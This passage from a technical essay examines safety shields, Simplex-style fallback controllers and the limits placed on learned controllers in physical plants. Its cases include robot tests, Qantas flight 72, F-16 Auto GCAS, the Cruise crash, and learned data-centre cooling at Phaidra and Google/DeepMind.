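But the policy does not have to behave as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose each step offers an action with a 4% chance of immediate failure and no later consequences. The shield allows it each time, and a policy that takes it at all 15 steps fails with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁵, or about 46%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to a common design that blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than a set factor. That design checks each step separately, so it guarantees nothing about the run as a whole.

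They also proved that when a rule concerns a probability, no shield can both enforce it and leave alone every policy that obeys it. In their example, the rule allows at most half of all runs to fail. Each run reaches state A or state B with equal probability, and each state has one harmless action and one that causes failure. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the states fails half the time, which the rule allows, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. A shield in state A cannot observe what the policy would have done in B. If it allows the harmful action in both states, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a policy that obeyed the rule.

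Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the branches it can't observe, and in their tests it permitted the same actions as the classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best, so it blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions but gives a weaker guarantee. They also built shields that start cautious and use logged decisions to permit more actions, stopping when permitting any more would break the rule. These were safe and much more permissive, but they can need very large logs.

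*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gets around the obstacle by requiring more information from the policy. The policy has a budget of permitted risk, and at each step it must divide the budget among the states that could come next. In the example, it could assign a risk of 100% to A and 0% to B, which averages 50%, but it must do so before chance determines which state occurs. This gives the shield enough information to admit every policy that obeys the rule and no others. It also makes the learning problem more complicated, because the policy must learn how to divide its risk budget as well as how to run the plant.

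### Does a shield cost performance?

In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that a shield need not make a policy worse at its task in the long run, although engineers often assume that it does. They consider a perfect shield, which blocks an action only if it could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Such a shield leaves every safe action available, so the best safe policy can act just as it would without the shield. For the learning program, the shield and the plant together amount to another plant, in which no action is unsafe, so a program that would find the best policy for an ordinary plant will find it for this one too.

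The comparison is with the best policy that never breaks the rule, so it does not count performance lost because the rule is stricter than necessary. The proof also assumes that the plant doesn't change over time, but a cooling plant's sensors drift and its heat exchangers foul. It does not cover a shield that blocks safe actions because its model is too cautious.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with the simulated car mentioned earlier and added a task in which the car circles quickly inside a square wall. They compared two approximate shields over five training runs each. One shield, which simulated each proposed action in advance and checked that the car could still stop safely afterwards, had no violations in either task. The other, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, had some violations, though fewer than the methods without a shield. With either shield, the car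 earned at least as much reward as without one. A car is an easy case because it is safe once it stops. A cooling plant has no equivalent safe state, since the building warms up when the plant stops.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a harder test. Two four-legged robots face each other on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In another version, one robot attacks and the other defends. Wu and colleagues compared policies trained with a shield in place with policies trained by four other methods. They also tested those four with the same shield added only after training. Each entry below comes from 31,200 simulated games, and "safe" means the robot committed no violation.

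| Training method | Wins, race | Safe, race | Wins, attack and defence | Safe, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the shield | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Ending each run at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, shield added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| The same, shield added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

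In the race, adding the shield after training made all four kinds of policy safer, by up to 22 percentage points, and changed their win rates by at most about 7 points. In attack and defence, policies trained by ending runs at a violation had a win rate 22 points lower with the shield than without it, and were no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the shield kept proposing actions it had to override.

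The policies were also tested on a real robot against a human opponent, with ten trials in each role. The robot trained with the shield completed its task in 70% of trials in both roles, and was safe in 80% as attacker and 90% as defender. The next best completed its task in 50% of trials as attacker and 60% as defender, and was safe in 60% and 80%. With ten trials per role, the gaps are only one or two games. The simulated results are much stronger evidence that a policy should train with the shield it will later use. But the shield is a learned approximation, and in simulation it still allowed violations in about one game in ten.

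### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

A shield's guarantee depends on the rule being correct, the model covering everything the real plant can do, and the sensors being accurate.

Muraccioli and colleagues tested a shield on a humanoid robot, but none of the shield's rules required the robot to stay upright. In 200 simulated trials, they gave the robot aggressive speed commands. Without the shield, the trials ended after a median of 2.6 seconds, 84% because a joint passed its limit and the rest because of a collision. With the shield, the robot stayed within all its joint and collision limits, but every trial ended in a fall after about three seconds. The shield prevented some kinds of hardware damage, but it could not make up for the policy's inability to keep the robot balanced under these commands.

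The model didn't match the real robot, whose actual mass differed from the manufacturer's description by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the total. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected part of the error and added a program that estimates unexplained forces. The shield then cut violations on the real robot from 10.04 to 0.80 per second, and all the remaining violations were of joint speed limits. In simulation, where the model matched the robot, the shield cut violations from 3.14 per second to zero.

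The water tank would fail in the same way. If the supply pipe could deliver 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102, and the shield would allow it. The proof doesn't cover this case. A shield only has to work in plants that fit its model, so in the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, the controller wins automatically if the plant does something the model rules out. Pranger and Könighofer say that writing the model is the main work left to the user of their software. The user also has to write a function that translates sensor readings into the model's states, and an error there would make the shield check the wrong state.

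Even with a sound rule and an accurate model, false readings can make a protective limit dangerous. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. Its flight computers ran conventional software, not a learned controller, but they enforced a flight envelope. If the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, rose too high, they pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traced the accident to false readings of this angle.

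Three units measured the angle, and the computers normally used the average of the first two readings. If one of those two suddenly differed from the other readings, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next reading. One unit had begun to send brief false values, and two of these came 1.2 seconds apart, so the computers accepted the second. In the investigators' reconstruction, a false reading of 50.6° and a true one of 2.3° gave an average of about 26°. The stall protection ordered 4° of nose-down movement from the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, and another automatic function added 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

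The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and 12 people had serious injuries. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

The protection responded as its designers intended for an aircraft about to stall. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations during development in 1991 and 1992 had not revealed the gap in the software. The same sensor unit had the same kind of fault on the same aircraft in 2006, without causing an upset. The accident was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, and the ATSB found that this rate was within the certification limit for a failure of this severity. The accident is therefore good evidence of how a protective limit can cause harm, but it doesn't show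 that such limits often do.

In a cooling plant, a false reading could go unnoticed for longer. If a thermometer got stuck at 43°F, a shield that relied on it would keep approving commands while the water warmed.

### Robust shields and the price of caution

One way to address these problems is to build the uncertainty into the shield, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do for the probabilities in the model. Their program uses data from past operation or a simulator to compute, for each unknown probability, a range that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield assumes the worst value in each range. In their experiments, shields that used single best estimates sometimes broke the safety requirement, while shields that used the ranges met it.

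With little data, a robust shield can block an action that an ordinary shield allows. Suppose that an action led to a violation in 2 of 100 past cases, and the rule allows a risk of up to 5%. The best estimate of the risk is 2%, so an ordinary shield allows the action. But the usual 95% range extends to about 7%, so a robust shield blocks it. With 20 violations in 1,000 cases, the best estimate is still 2%, but the range extends only to about 3%, so both shields allow the action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues likewise found that their shields reduced reward less as the number of samples grew.

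These samples may be hard to get on a working plant. Operators avoid states near the limits, so their records contain few samples from those states, and the shield will be most cautious there. If the plant changes, old samples also become misleading, and the stated confidence does not account for that.

Barrier functions also have robust versions, which tighten the condition to allow for an error of known maximum size. In the cooling example, if the predicted temperature may be wrong by 0.3°F, the shield allows a prediction of at most 43.2°F instead of 43.5°F. If it may be wrong by 0.5°F, the shield allows no predicted warming, although the water is still two degrees below its limit. An engineer also has to choose the maximum error. If it is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, the plant wastes energy cooling the water more than necessary.

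This approach suits small, bounded errors. The false reading on flight 72 was wrong by about 48 degrees, and no flight envelope could allow for that much error and still let the aircraft fly normally. Airbus instead redesigned how the computers process the readings, so that the same pattern of false values would no longer get through.

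## When does control return to fixed rules, and is that fallback safe?

Sometimes no available command passes a shield's check, as happened with the simulated humanoid robot of Muraccioli and colleagues. Another controller then has to take over, and in a plant this is usually the old sequence of operations. The standard design for this handover is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

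### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, such as a learned policy, and a simple fallback controller that engineers trust. A monitor checks the plant at regular intervals and selects which controller sends the commands. It switches from the learned controller to the fallback when waiting any longer could leave the fallback unable to keep the plant within every limit.

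The Simplex monitor therefore works with a smaller safe set than a perfect shield does, because the limits must hold under the commands its particular fallback would give, not just under some possible sequence of commands. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, stress that the size and shape of such a set depend on the controller. For example, a car moving at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if its fallback brakes at 8 m/s², but 50 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². At that speed, a car 40 metres from a wall can avoid hitting it only with the harder-braking fallback.

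The main attraction is that engineers have to verify only the monitor and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification gets no harder when the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the main controller changes. The approach therefore suits a controller that retrains every day.

However, the monitor and the fallback must keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects a plant only from faults in the complex controller. If an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the fallback, the plant loses that protection.

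### When the monitor has to switch

The switching condition follows from how fast the plant can approach a limit and how long the fallback takes to stop it. For a limit on water temperature, let:

- L be the limit and T the present temperature,
- r be the fastest rate at which the water can warm,
- τ be the fallback's response time, from the switch until the water stops warming,
- Δ be the time between two checks by the monitor.

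If the monitor doesn't switch now, its next opportunity comes after Δ, when the water may be warmer by r · Δ. The fallback then needs τ to stop the rise, during which the water may warm by another r · τ. The learned controller can therefore stay in charge only while

T + r · Δ + r · τ ≤ L

Rearranging this gives a condition on time:

(L − T) / r ≥ τ + Δ

The left side is the time the water would take to reach the limit if it warmed at its fastest rate. The monitor has to switch to the fallback once this time is shorter than the fallback's response time plus one interval between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common version of this method, in which engineers shrink the set of recoverable states by the plant's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time step.

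Suppose the limit is 45°F, the water warms by at most 0.1°F per minute, and the fixed rules need ten minutes to stop a rise. If the monitor checks every minute, the water can warm for up to 11 minutes, or 1.1°F, so the monitor switches to the fixed rules above 43.9°F. If it checks every five minutes, the water can warm by up to 1.5°F, so it switches above 43.5°F.

These figures are accurate only if the estimates of r and τ are. If scale in the heat exchangers lengthens the response from ten minutes to fifteen and nobody updates the monitor, the water can be at 44.0°F when control switches to the fixed rules and reach 45.5°F before it stops warming.

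Overestimating r or τ is safe, but the monitor then switches too early and the plant loses the benefit of the learned controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to reduce this loss. They worked out in advance which states each of several fallback controllers could recover from, and the monitor used the results that fitted the current conditions. They tested the method on a wheeled robot following a path under a controller trained to imitate examples. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults, and the monitor's calculation took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

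The monitor can also simulate the fallback while the system runs and switch to it when the simulated recovery only just succeeds. Hobbs and colleagues note that this works better in changing surroundings, but that the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends. The forecast is therefore less reliable for a slow plant, which needs a longer one.

### Handing over and handing back

A sudden switch to the fixed rules can cause trouble. If the learned controller has set the chilled water to 50°F and the fixed rules set it to 44°F, the chillers' setpoint drops six degrees at once. If the fallback has its own PID loop, the integral term may also have kept adding up errors while the loop's commands had no effect. Engineers can prevent a jump by resetting that term at the switch so that the fallback's first command matches the learned controller's last.

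Another remedy is to blend the two commands:

command = (1 − σ) · learned + σ · fallback

The fallback's weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the plant approaches the limit. If the learned controller wants a pump at 60% and the fallback wants it at 90%, a weight of 0.5 gives 75%. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes such weights to avoid sudden transitions. But Jäger and colleagues warn that blends are hard to prove safe, because conflicting commands can cancel out. If one controller would steer left around an obstacle and the other would steer right, averaging their commands would send the vehicle straight into it.

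Returning control too soon can also make the plant switch back and forth between two sets of commands. Suppose the learned controller resumes control as soon as the water falls below 43.9°F. If its commands caused the warming, the water may rise above that limit again within minutes and trigger the fallback again. Repeated switching wears out equipment, and chillers that are allowed to start only once every two hours couldn't follow the commands.

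One solution is a gap between the two thresholds, such as switching to the fallback at 43.9°F and returning at 43°F. Another is a minimum time under the fallback, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses to make sure the system has settled before the high-performance controller resumes. Hobbs and colleagues also describe systems in which a human operator returns control after assessing the problem. This makes sense when nobody knows why the switch happened. Cool water suggests that the fallback worked, but the bad retraining or faulty sensor that caused the switch may still be there.

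### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

US Air Force F-16s have carried a switch of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a fixed recovery manoeuvre, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

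In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor called on the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere, and only third to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them with no protection. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it depends on has failed.

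To define needless intervention, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. Pilots can also select smaller buffers for low flying, but these give less protection.

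Shapiro's Air Force article *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, both counts are some years old, and neither count includes crashes the system failed to prevent. Even so, this record is strong evidence that a monitor can wait until almost the last moment and still hand over control in time.

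Auto GCAS, however, protects human pilots, who avoid the ground anyway, so it rarely has to act. A learned controller that saves energy by running close to a limit may spend most of its time near the point where the fallback takes over. Auto GCAS also needs roughly the same height to recover the aircraft regardless of how the pilot flew earlier. In a plant, operators may see a learned controller's success as a reason to remove the safety margin that the fallback needs.

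### How a fallback loses its margin

In liquid-cooled AI data centres, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds when a large training job starts. The company Phaidra (2026) says that conventional PID cooling takes three to five minutes to respond, because it reacts only after the coolant warms up. The chips may then slow down to avoid damage. Operators therefore keep the coolant colder than it would otherwise need to be, a practice GeekWire also described in its report on Phaidra.

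Phaidra's learned controller reads the electrical power of the racks, which rises before the coolant temperature does. The company said in a March 2026 announcement that this cuts the effective delay to under ten seconds, and that tests on working systems showed 75 to 80% less overshoot than with well-tuned PID control. It concluded that data centres can safely run warmer coolant, which takes less energy to produce.

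Suppose the coolant must stay at or below 45°C, the coolant temperature that NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* gives for the company's newest equipment. Suppose also that a load spike warms the coolant by 1°C per minute until the controller responds, and that the warming then stops. The fallback PID rules take 3 to 5 minutes to respond, so the coolant must start at least 3 to 5°C below the limit. With the learned controller, which responds in ten seconds, a margin of less than 0.2°C is enough.

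| Normal coolant temperature | Peak under the learned controller | Peak under the PID rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40°C | 40.2°C | 43 to 45°C |
| 42°C | 42.2°C | 45 to 47°C |
| 44.5°C | 44.7°C | 47.5 to 49.5°C |

At 40°C, either controller stays within the limit during a load spike. At 44.5°C, the learned controller still does, but under the fixed rules the temperature would exceed the limit by 2.5 to 4.5°C, because the coolant would reach 45°C in half a minute, long before the rules had any effect. Operators could still switch to the rules at any time, but at 44.5°C doing so would not protect the plant from a spike.

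A proper Simplex monitor would prevent this. With a response time of five minutes, it would switch to the rules at about 40°C, so the learned controller would never run the plant at 44.5°C. But that would eliminate the saving from warmer coolant. To keep that saving, an operator has to make the old rules respond faster or stop using them as the fallback for load spikes.

The warming rate of 1°C per minute is an assumption, but Phaidra's other figures are consistent with it. *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) reports overshoots of 3 to 5°C under conventional control and less than 0.5°C under the learned controller. The company's product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, gives 5 to 6°C and about 1°C. By these figures, a margin of 0.5°C would be tight even for the learned controller.

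The danger may be smaller than the table suggests. The chips slow down when they get too hot, so the likely result is lost computing time rather than damage. If the learned controller fails while the load is steady, the fixed rules may have time to cool the water before the next spike. The rules could also react much faster without any learning. Most of their delay comes from waiting for a temperature reading, and an engineer could write a fixed rule that increases cooling whenever rack power rises.

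But lowering the setpoint again may be difficult. The company also says that a site with its learned controller needs less cooling equipment, because it doesn't need extra capacity to absorb spikes. Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) likewise promises lower capital costs for cooling. If a site leaves out chillers for this reason, it may be unable to bring its coolant back down to 40°C on a hot day, whichever controller is running.

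Neither the March announcement nor the product page describes a fallback for the liquid-cooling controller. Phaidra's *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024) does describe safeguards for the company's earlier plant controllers. Those plants keep a programmed sequence of operations for the worst case. They return to local control if a sensor drifts, the network connection fails or a limit is misconfigured, and operators can take over by hand. Google's cooling system has a comparable failover.

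These safeguards specify when to leave the learned controller, but they don't ensure that the local controls still have enough room when they take over. The same article recommends starting with tight limits and loosening them as operators become more comfortable with the system. Each loosening can use up room that the fallback needs, and good results from the learned controller are no evidence of how the fallback would perform under the looser limits.

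### The Cruise accident

A fallback can also do harm if it responds to the wrong situation. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned.

The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact and begun to pull over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because the software detected a slipping wheel, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

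The investigators found no hardware or software failure. The manoeuvre might have been reasonable after a side impact, but the software chose it using tracking data that no longer included the pedestrian. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. Staff at a remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

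Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for those staff, even if it blocked the road. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced the design. Cruise then changed the fallback, recalling all 950 of its cars for a software update that makes them stay still in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). Staying still isn't always safe either, since a stationary car can block an ambulance or fire engine.

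A cooling plant can have the same weakness if its learned controller and its fixed rules share a thermometer. If that thermometer sticks, switching to the rules won't help.

### What a fallback has to pass

A plant's fixed rules may have run it safely for years, but only at the temperatures and with the spare capacity it had then. To be a safe fallback now, they must be able to recover the plant from the conditions in which the learned controller operates. Data centre operators should test this on a hot day, starting at the warmest coolant temperature the learned controller may choose and switching to the rules just as a large job begins. If the coolant would exceed its limit before the rules took effect, the operators need a lower setpoint, faster rules or another protection, such as automatically cutting the computing load.

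Tests also have to cover faults that could disable both controllers or give them false data, such as a crashed server, a lost network connection or a stuck sensor. If people are meant to take over, they need practice. Tests have to be repeated after installation, because heat exchangers foul and a self-tuning controller can move the plant into untested conditions.

Few plants could match the number of tests behind Auto GCAS. If a plant switches to its fixed rules once a month for a year and recovers every time, the operators can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 22%. Simulations allow many more trials, including ones too dangerous to run on the real plant, but their results depend on how well the simulator reproduces the fallback's delay.

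## How did Google and DeepMind put limits around learned cooling control?

Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known use of a learned controller in a physical plant. It grew out of a forecasting exercise by Jim Gao, an engineer on the data-centre team. He trained neural networks on the team's operating records during the working time that Google lets employees spend on their own projects, and Google published the work in 2014. According to Google's *Better data centers through machine learning*, the team already calculated an efficiency figure every 30 seconds and tracked the servers' load, the outdoor air temperature and the settings of the cooling equipment.

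That figure is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.12, cooling and other overhead use 12 units of energy for every 100 the computers use.

### Recommendations carried out by operators

In July 2016, Google announced that its AI subsidiary DeepMind had used such predictions to recommend cooling settings. One group of neural networks predicted the average future PUE, and the system used it to find settings that would lower PUE. Two more groups predicted the temperature and pressure in the data centre over the next hour, so that the system could check whether a recommendation would break an operating limit. The first version therefore already had observation constraints. As a last safeguard, operators vetted each recommendation and made the change themselves.

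In tests on a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, which Google said was equivalent to a 15% cut in PUE overhead. By these figures, cooling made up about three eighths of the overhead. If the PUE was 1.12 beforehand, the change would bring it to about 1.10 and save less than 2% of the site's total energy.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 40% figure the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that savings reported for such systems are not always comparable and may not reliably predict what another operator would save. Data Centre Magazine (2026) gives the figure as a result for Google's whole global fleet, although the 2016 announcement reported it from one live data centre.

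### Direct control

The operators learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But following them took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced the resulting system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. It sent commands straight to the cooling plant and was already running in several data centres.

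Every five minutes, a program in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety limits and sent it to the data centre. The local control system checked the command against its own limits before carrying it out.

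This removed the person who had judged each command. It is hard to tell how much protection that person had provided. Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI* reports that, according to Gao, the system had suggested reducing the flow of water that carries heat away when conventional logic was to increase it. An operator who vetted that suggestion by ordinary engineering judgement would have rejected a good command. The operator would have had to trust the system's predictions to tell it apart from a bad one.

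Gamble and Gao listed eight safety mechanisms that were to take over this work.

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards commands whose predicted benefit is too uncertain |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each command against the operators' list of limits in the cloud, then against the local system's own limits |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program and the plant in contact |
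| Continuous monitoring | Watches whether the AI system breaks a safety limit |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state if it does |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant whenever AI control ends |
| Human override | Lets operators take over at any time and supersedes any AI command |

These eight protections are not all independent. Monitoring, failover, smooth transfer and the backup rules are successive stages of one handover, so a fault in any of them could disrupt it. If the monitor misses a violation, the automatic failover never starts. Uncertainty estimation and two-layer verification instead stop a command before it reaches the equipment.

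How much the second check helps depends on where its limits come from. Suppose operators allow a water temperature of up to 80°F in the cloud program when the equipment can tolerate only 75°F. If they copied that limit into the local system, both checks would pass a setpoint of 78°F. The second check would still catch a command corrupted by a software bug or a bad connection, but it would reject the 78°F setpoint only if somebody had worked out the local limit separately, for example from the equipment manual.

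All eight mechanisms rely on predefined limits. Gamble and Gao wrote that operators define these limits and keep full control of the operating boundaries, but they didn't publish the limits or explain how operators chose them. They also didn't report how uncertain a command had to be before the program discarded it, or how often the plants had fallen back to their rules. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind take 2 AI to control Googles data center cooling* (2018) noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished. The design is sensible, but outsiders can't check how well it worked without this information.

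### A narrow range and a rising saving

Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used. Gamble and Gao described this as giving up some energy savings for safety and reliability, and they planned to widen the range later.

Even within that range, the reported performance improved quickly. It was measured by the electrical power needed per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removal. Compared with the period before AI control, the system was 12% better at launch and about 30% better nine months later. A plant that had needed 0.50 kW per ton would have needed 0.44 and then 0.35. Over the same months, training examples rose from about 12 million to more than 80 million.

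Gamble and Gao attributed the improvement to the additional data. That is plausible, but a comparison with the past can't separate learning from other changes, such as new equipment or different weather. They plotted an average over the trailing twelve months, which evens out the seasons only once it covers a full year of AI control, and the system had been in place for only months. One gain they described was also seasonal. Dan Fuenffinger, a data-centre operator, was impressed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

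Fuenffinger added, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." Engineers do improve rules by revising them, so a fair test would compare a learned controller with recently tuned rules. DeepMind and Google later ran such a test in other buildings.

### Was it reinforcement learning?

The public sources don't rule out that the data-centre system uses predictive control, so Rawat doesn't count it as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, although press accounts usually describe it that way. In predictive control, a model forecasts the effect of each possible command, and a search picks the best one. The five-minute cycle of 2018 fits that description.

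Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, wrote in 2022 that the core of their reinforcement learning algorithm, BCOOLER, was similar to the one that controlled Google's data centres. This is the best evidence for the usual description of Google's controller as reinforcement learning, but the comparison is only one sentence long. BCOOLER also forecasts the effects of commands and searches for the best one. It counts as reinforcement learning because it kept trying new commands on the plant and retraining on the results.

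Whether Google's system also explored in this way matters for the limits, but Gamble and Gao mentioned only the opposite policy, in which the program eliminated uncertain commands. If the system followed only that policy, the data centres were exposed to less risk than the buildings where BCOOLER ran.

### What Google has published since

Google has published little about the system since 2018. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) presents the company's case that AI can help the environment. Its passages on making data centres efficient and choosing between water and air cooling for each site do not mention learned control of the cooling plant. Neither does Google's web page on its data centres, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, which reports an average PUE of 1.09 across the fleet in 2025. That figure reflects the design of the buildings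 and machines as well as how they are run, so it can't show whether the learned controller is still in use.

Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, lists Google as a current user of the technology and says DeepMind's system adjusts chillers and pumps by itself every five minutes. This third-party account closely matches what Google announced in 2018. Google may well still use the system, perhaps in a much-changed form, but it does not publicly disclose what limits apply today, whether the operating range has widened, or how many sites still run under AI control.

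The paper by Luo and colleagues is therefore the best available source on how this family of controllers works inside its limits. BCOOLER's task was harder than controlling the cooling in Google's data centres. It ran several chillers at once, which meant many more possible commands and more limits, and it served buildings whose cooling load changes with the number of people in them, while the load in the data centres is fairly stable.

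### How BCOOLER chose a command

Each of BCOOLER's ten neural networks took 62 inputs (the 50 measurements and the 12 settings of a possible command) and made 25 predictions. One was the average power the plant would draw over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 covered one observation constraint each, giving the highest future reading if the limit was a maximum and the lowest if it was a minimum.

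Every five minutes, the program went through these steps:

1. It generated candidate commands by varying the current settings. Most of the changes were small, for fine adjustment, and a few were large.
2. It applied the action constraints to one setting at a time and dropped forbidden values at once, so that it never had to build the full combinations containing them. If more than 100,000 candidates remained, it kept a random selection of about that number.
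3. It ran all the candidates through the networks and removed those that might break an observation constraint, with the allowance for disagreement among the networks described earlier.
4. It scored the rest on predicted power and sent the best one to the building management system. In the 5% of decisions reserved for exploration, it chose at random instead, with better-scoring commands more likely to win.

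The program also adjusted each command's score for disagreement among the networks. In ordinary decisions, it added the standard deviation of their predictions to the predicted power, which favored commands with more certain predictions. When exploring, it subtracted the deviation, so it learned most from commands that looked promising but uncertain. Suppose the networks predict that command A will draw 500 kW, with a standard deviation of 20, and that command B will draw 510 kW, with a standard deviation of 5. In an ordinary decision, A counts as 520 kW and B as 515, so the program sends B. When it explores, A counts as 480 kW and B as 505, so A becomes the more likely choice.

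Luo and colleagues had BCOOLER search a list of possible commands because the more common design, in which one network outputs a command directly, would have been hard to keep within so many interacting limits. They also considered penalizing violations, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. They relied on the predictions instead, and adjusted BCOOLER by hand when these were not enough.

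They also kept some decisions away from the networks. Handwritten rules set the number of running chillers. BCOOLER also did not control the order in which the chillers took turns, because it looked only 15 minutes ahead. Operators could change that order only every few weeks, and had to balance the machines' running hours over a similar period.

### Predictions that ignored the command

The filter for observation constraints works only if the networks can predict what a command will do, and at first they couldn't. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from the old rules, and many settings had hardly ever changed in that time. A network could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone. When the team altered the settings in a test, the early networks often gave the same prediction as before.

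This would disable the filter without any visible error. For example, a network might learn to predict a peak water temperature of 44°F on a mild afternoon whatever the command. With a limit of 45°F, the filter would then pass every command, including one that would warm the water to 47°F. On a hotter afternoon, the network might predict 46°F for every command, and the filter would reject even those that would have kept the water cold. The network's average error on the old records could still be small.

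The team responded with tests based on engineering knowledge. In the plant's data, for example, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons and less than one at about 800 tons. A test would change the number of chillers from two to one in a recorded moment at low load and check whether the predicted energy use fell. Luo and colleagues collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the test results into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to put a new model into service. They then gave each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, but they accepted that to get networks that responded properly to commands.

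The model still got some relationships wrong, such as the effect of the number of condenser pumps on energy use. To fix this, the team discarded the records from the old rules, which held about ten times as much data, and trained only on data that BCOOLER had produced while exploring. In this plant, safe operation under fixed rules had therefore left little usable evidence about what would happen outside them. To learn to predict violations reliably, the controller had to try commands whose effects it could not yet predict well.

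### Comparing it with the old rules

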